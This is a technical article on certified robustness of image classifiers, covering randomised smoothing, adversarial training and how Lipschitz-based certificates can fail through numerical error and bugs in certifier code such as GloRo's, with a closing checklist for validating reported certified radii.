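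Some researchers think accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Tsipras and colleagues, among others, constructed data distributions on which no classifier can have both. This happens when an attacker can make the classes overlap by moving each input by up to ε. An extreme case is two identical photographs with different labels.

For the usual benchmarks and radii, there is little sign of such overlap. The LiResNet paper cites earlier work which found that perfect robust accuracy is achievable on many standard datasets, and Prach and Lampert point to human vision, which is both accurate and insensitive to small changes. (Human accuracy is partly a matter of definition, since people supplied the labels.)

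ImageNet is a harder case. Hu and colleagues note that it has mislabelled images, and that many photographs show several objects although only one counts as correct. If a picture contains both a desk and a keyboard, a small change might reasonably change the answer. Such images limit ordinary classifiers as well, but they reduce accuracy more when the network must also score the correct class above the others by a margin. Nobody has measured how much of the 19-point gap they cause.

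### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than any 1-Lipschitz network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had certified 71% at the same radius by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The 1-Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a smaller radius of 0.141.

This result also bears on the question of an inherent trade-off, because smoothing is a Lipschitz constraint in disguise. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns class i to x after adding noise with standard deviation σ, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(pᵢ(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier. Multiplying these scores by σ therefore gives each score a constant of at most 1 and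 leaves the prediction unchanged. The half-margin rule then gives

certified radius = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

So there are functions with 1-Lipschitz scores that are accurate and robust on most ImageNet images, apart from a small sampling uncertainty. Researchers lack a way to train a network that computes such a function in one pass. The comparison is uneven, however, because the smoothed classifier used large models that others had already trained.

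Each smoothing certificate has a chance of being false, usually set at 0.1%, and takes about 100,000 runs of the network. LiResNet can certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, while papers on smoothing typically test 500 or 1,000 of them. With 1,000 images, the 71% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling alone.

The number of runs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the permitted failure rate α falls, contrary to what Hu and colleagues write. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the proven lower limit on p₁ is α^(1/n), so reducing α from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of runs needed for the same radius. Certifying a large radius at a fixed noise level is much harder, because it requires proving that p₁ is extremely close to 1.

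### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds no computation at inference, since the finished classifier runs once per image, but it does not guarantee robustness. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is far higher than any certified accuracy. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used generated training images and reported 84.9% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of about 95%. The largest LipNeXt network has a similar standard accuracy, 92.7%, but its certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42.

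Part of this 29-point difference may come from adversarial examples that the attacks missed, and part from robust predictions that the proofs failed to certify. The 84.9% is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an accurate classifier with such robustness exists, but years of attacks on similar networks make it plausible that the true figure is not much lower.

Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images, and it kept 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This figure isn't comparable with the l2 results here because the attack could change every colour value by up to a small fixed amount. Bartoldson and colleagues used their scaling law to predict that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations,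 roughly a billion times as many as their own training run.

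## When can a provable bound fail in practice?

The theorem behind the certified radius assumes exact operations on real numbers, but the program that computes the radius stops iterations early, cuts off infinite series and rounds almost every result. These errors can make the network's true Lipschitz constant larger than the one in the formula. The certified radius is then too large, and an attacker may be able to change a prediction that the program certified.

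Small errors in layer norms multiply through the network. Suppose each of 20 layers should have norm 1 but has norm 1.001. The network's Lipschitz bound is then 1.001²⁰, or about 1.020, and every certified radius shrinks by about 2%. At 1.01 per layer, the bound is about 1.22 and every radius shrinks by 18%. To certify an image at radius 36/255, the network would then need a margin of 0.244 instead of 0.200.

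If each layer's Lipschitz constant has a proven upper bound, the correction is simply to use the product of these bounds as L. But only some sources of error come with such a bound.

### Errors inside the layers

Power iteration does not give an upper bound on a layer's spectral norm, but it can still be used during training if an upper bound is computed for the final weights, for example by Gram iteration.

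Some layers amplify errors in the estimated norm. CPL divides by the square of the estimate s, so if the true norm is ‖W‖, the layer's Lipschitz constant can reach 2(‖W‖/s)² − 1. An estimate that is 1% too low allows a constant of 1.041, about 4% above the intended bound of 1.

**SOC's truncated series** has the error bound given earlier, so with 12 terms each layer's norm is at most 1.0000024. Raising the limit on ‖J‖, the norm of the operator in the exponent, from 1.8 to 2 would raise the error bound only to 0.0000086. The number of terms matters much more, because with six terms the error bound is 0.047. Training with fewer terms does no harm as long as the certified network uses enough.

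BCOP's orthogonalisation also stops after a finite number of steps, but the certificate still holds. Brau and colleagues note that implementations rescale the starting matrix to a norm of at most 1. Even if a poor estimate leaves the norm as high as 2, the first Björck step brings it down to 1 or less, because each step maps any singular value from 0 to 2 to a number between −1 and 1.

If BCOP's iteration stops before converging, its projectors P are inexact, with eigenvalues p between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue p, the pair [P, I − P] multiplies a wave by p + (1 − p)eⁱᵃ, whose absolute value is at most p + (1 − p) = 1. The layer may shrink some inputs, but apart from rounding it remains 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius needs no correction.

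A bound proved for one type of **padding or image size** may fail for another. A BCOP kernel is orthogonal on circular images of any size, so zero padding can only reduce the norm of its outputs. But for other kernels, a norm computed for one image size may be wrong for another. The kernel (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) has norm 1 on a circular signal of three numbers and norm 1.67 on one of four, because only the longer signal can alternate between 1 and −1 all the way round. Computing the norm for the deployed image size avoids this problem. With zero padding, that means using the slightly enlarged circular image described earlier.

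Padding that copies the border pixels is riskier. With a border one pixel wide, each corner value appears four times, so padding alone can double the l2 distance between two inputs. Unless a tighter bound is available for the padding and convolution together, each such layer doubles the network's bound.

**Low-precision storage** changes the weights. The float16 format rounds each weight by a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The squared entries of an n by n orthogonal matrix add up to n, so rounding can raise its spectral norm by at most 0.0005√n. For n = 1,024 this is 0.016. The real increase is usually much smaller because the errors partly cancel, but proving that requires computing the norm of the rounded matrix. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision while maintaining its constraint during training.

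The table gives the consequences for 20 identical layers and an image with a margin of 0.5. These are worst cases, and the true Lipschitz constants may be lower.

| Source of error | Largest norm per layer | Bound for 20 layers | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.354 |
| SOC with 12 terms | 1.0000024 | 1.00005 | 0.354 |
| Orthogonal 1,024 by 1,024 matrix stored in float16 | 1.016 | 1.36 | 0.259 |
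| CPL with a norm estimate 1% too low | 1.041 | 2.22 | 0.159 |
| SOC with six terms | 1.047 | 2.52 | 0.140 |
| Copied border pixels | 2 | About 1 million | 0.0000003 |

### Flaws in GloRo's certifier

Even when the theorem is correct, a bound can also fail because of mistakes in the code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the reference implementation of GloRo, which trains unconstrained weights and computes a Lipschitz bound from them.

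Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stays practically the same. GloRo's program still reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

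The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. Power iteration should rescale its vector to length 1 in every round, but the program divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The extra term is harmless at ordinary lengths, but when a layer has tiny weights, the length can be far below 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrinks in every round instead of returning to length 1, and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program estimated a norm of 0.0000094. The relative error grows as the weights get smaller, so halving one layer's weights lowers the estimate by a larger factor than doubling the next layer's weights raises it.

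Tobler and colleagues found two more flaws:

- **Tied scores.** When looking for the strongest rival, the program should exclude only the predicted class, but it excluded every class with the same score. If all the scores were equal, no rival was left and the program certified the image at any radius, although the image lay exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues could find such inputs by gradient descent for their MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.
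- **Underflow.** With weights of around 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest that the number format handles normally, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0. It then certified every output at every radius.

They repair this with a new certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. The program bounds each norm from above by Gram iteration, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a bound on the norm of the part it discarded. It also rounds square roots upwards. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms.

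The safer program certifies almost as many images as GloRo's own program. On an MNIST network with GloRo training, it gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3, which is 0.01 percentage points lower than GloRo's program gave. On CIFAR-10, it gave 35.95% at radius 0.141, which is 0.22 points lower. GloRo's results were therefore nearly right for these normally trained networks. The flaws are dangerous mainly when somebody chooses the weights or inputs to exploit them, for example by publishing a network that only appears robust.

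Computing the bounds on a laptop took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though this is needed only once per network. The certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks without biases, but not yet convolutions.

### Rounding while the network runs

The Dafny proof covers the certifier's arithmetic but assumes that the network computes its scores in real numbers, whereas deployed networks use floating point. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, had already used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of one neural network. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the true robust radius, and this slack might absorb such errors.

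*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested for false certificates in the three networks certified by the Dafny program. A search close to the decision boundary found them for all three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii, with ordinary test images and 32-bit arithmetic, an attack found no false certificates.

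It did find some after Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and a compensating bias to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the fine detail in the scores before the large values cancel.

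The altered network had 98.33% accuracy, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search may have missed others.

A larger Lipschitz constant can't correct this error. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the computed function has no useful Lipschitz constant. The certificate needs a separate allowance instead. Suppose rounding changes no score by more than e anywhere within the radius. The margin can then be wrong by 2e at the original image and by another 2e at the perturbed one, which gives

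certified radius = (margin − 4e) / (√2 L).

With a margin of 0.5, L = 1 and e = 0.001, the radius falls from 0.354 to 0.351. The bound e has to hold for every image within the radius, so measuring the error at the original image isn't enough.

Murray derives bounds on this deviation and checks the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. Murray's certifier runs Gram iteration in 64-bit floating point and tracks the rounding error, which is much faster than using exact fractions. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had disproved. Certified accuracy fell little except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's errors at higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss.

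These tests used fully connected networks. The theory also assumes an activation that acts on each value separately, so it doesn't directly cover MaxMin, which most of the 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks described earlier use.

### A bound claimed from a few rounds

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (May 2026), whose five-round claim failed on a simple example earlier, presents a network called HyCAS. Besides ordinary convolutions, HyCAS has random filters that it redraws for every batch. It estimates their norms with only two rounds of power iteration, starting from a new random vector for each image, and averages the estimates over the batch. Averaging makes the result less variable but doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because every estimate is at most the true norm.

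The proof also concludes that a stack of blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 because each block does, but the constant for ten such blocks could reach 1,024. To correct this, the training algorithm ends by multiplying the estimated block bounds and scaling down the last layer. That would work if the estimates were upper bounds, but for ten blocks it would also divide the margins by 512. The proof also assumes that the random masks in each block don't depend on the features they multiply, but the masks in the appendix are computed partly from those features.

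Some of the reported robustness doesn't depend on this proof. HyCAS also uses randomised smoothing, which is valid whatever the layer norms are, and its certification algorithm returns the larger of the smoothing and Lipschitz radii. But with the paper's settings and noise of σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing can't certify a radius above about 0.95, and the paper reports 36.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1 with that noise. Those certificates presumably come from the Lipschitz bound, or from a variant of smoothing that the paper describes as optional.

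To support its Lipschitz claim, HyCAS would need an upper bound on every convolution. The paper describes the exact Fourier calculation for circular padding, which would bound the fixed filters, apart from rounding. Each newly drawn random filter would need its own upper bound, or the network could use a fixed set of filters and check them once. The masks would have to be independent of the features, and the certificate would need to use the product of all the block bounds.

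### What to check

A reported radius is a certificate only if it passes all of these checks:

1. **Every component has a proven upper bound.** This includes pooling, residual sums, input normalisation and the last layer. An estimate from below doesn't count, however many rounds produced it.
2. **The bounds apply to the deployed network.** Someone has computed or checked them after the last training step and after any conversion to lower precision, for the image size and padding in use.
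3. **The bounds include their own numerical error.** The program adds the truncation error of any series or iteration and rounds upwards when it computes and multiplies the norms.
4. **The margin allows for rounding in the network.** The allowance holds throughout the certified radius.
5. **The code handles extreme cases correctly.** It refuses to certify tied scores, and it doesn't underestimate the norms of layers with tiny weights. Attacks within the certified radius are a useful further test, because a single success disproves the certificate, but their failure proves nothing.
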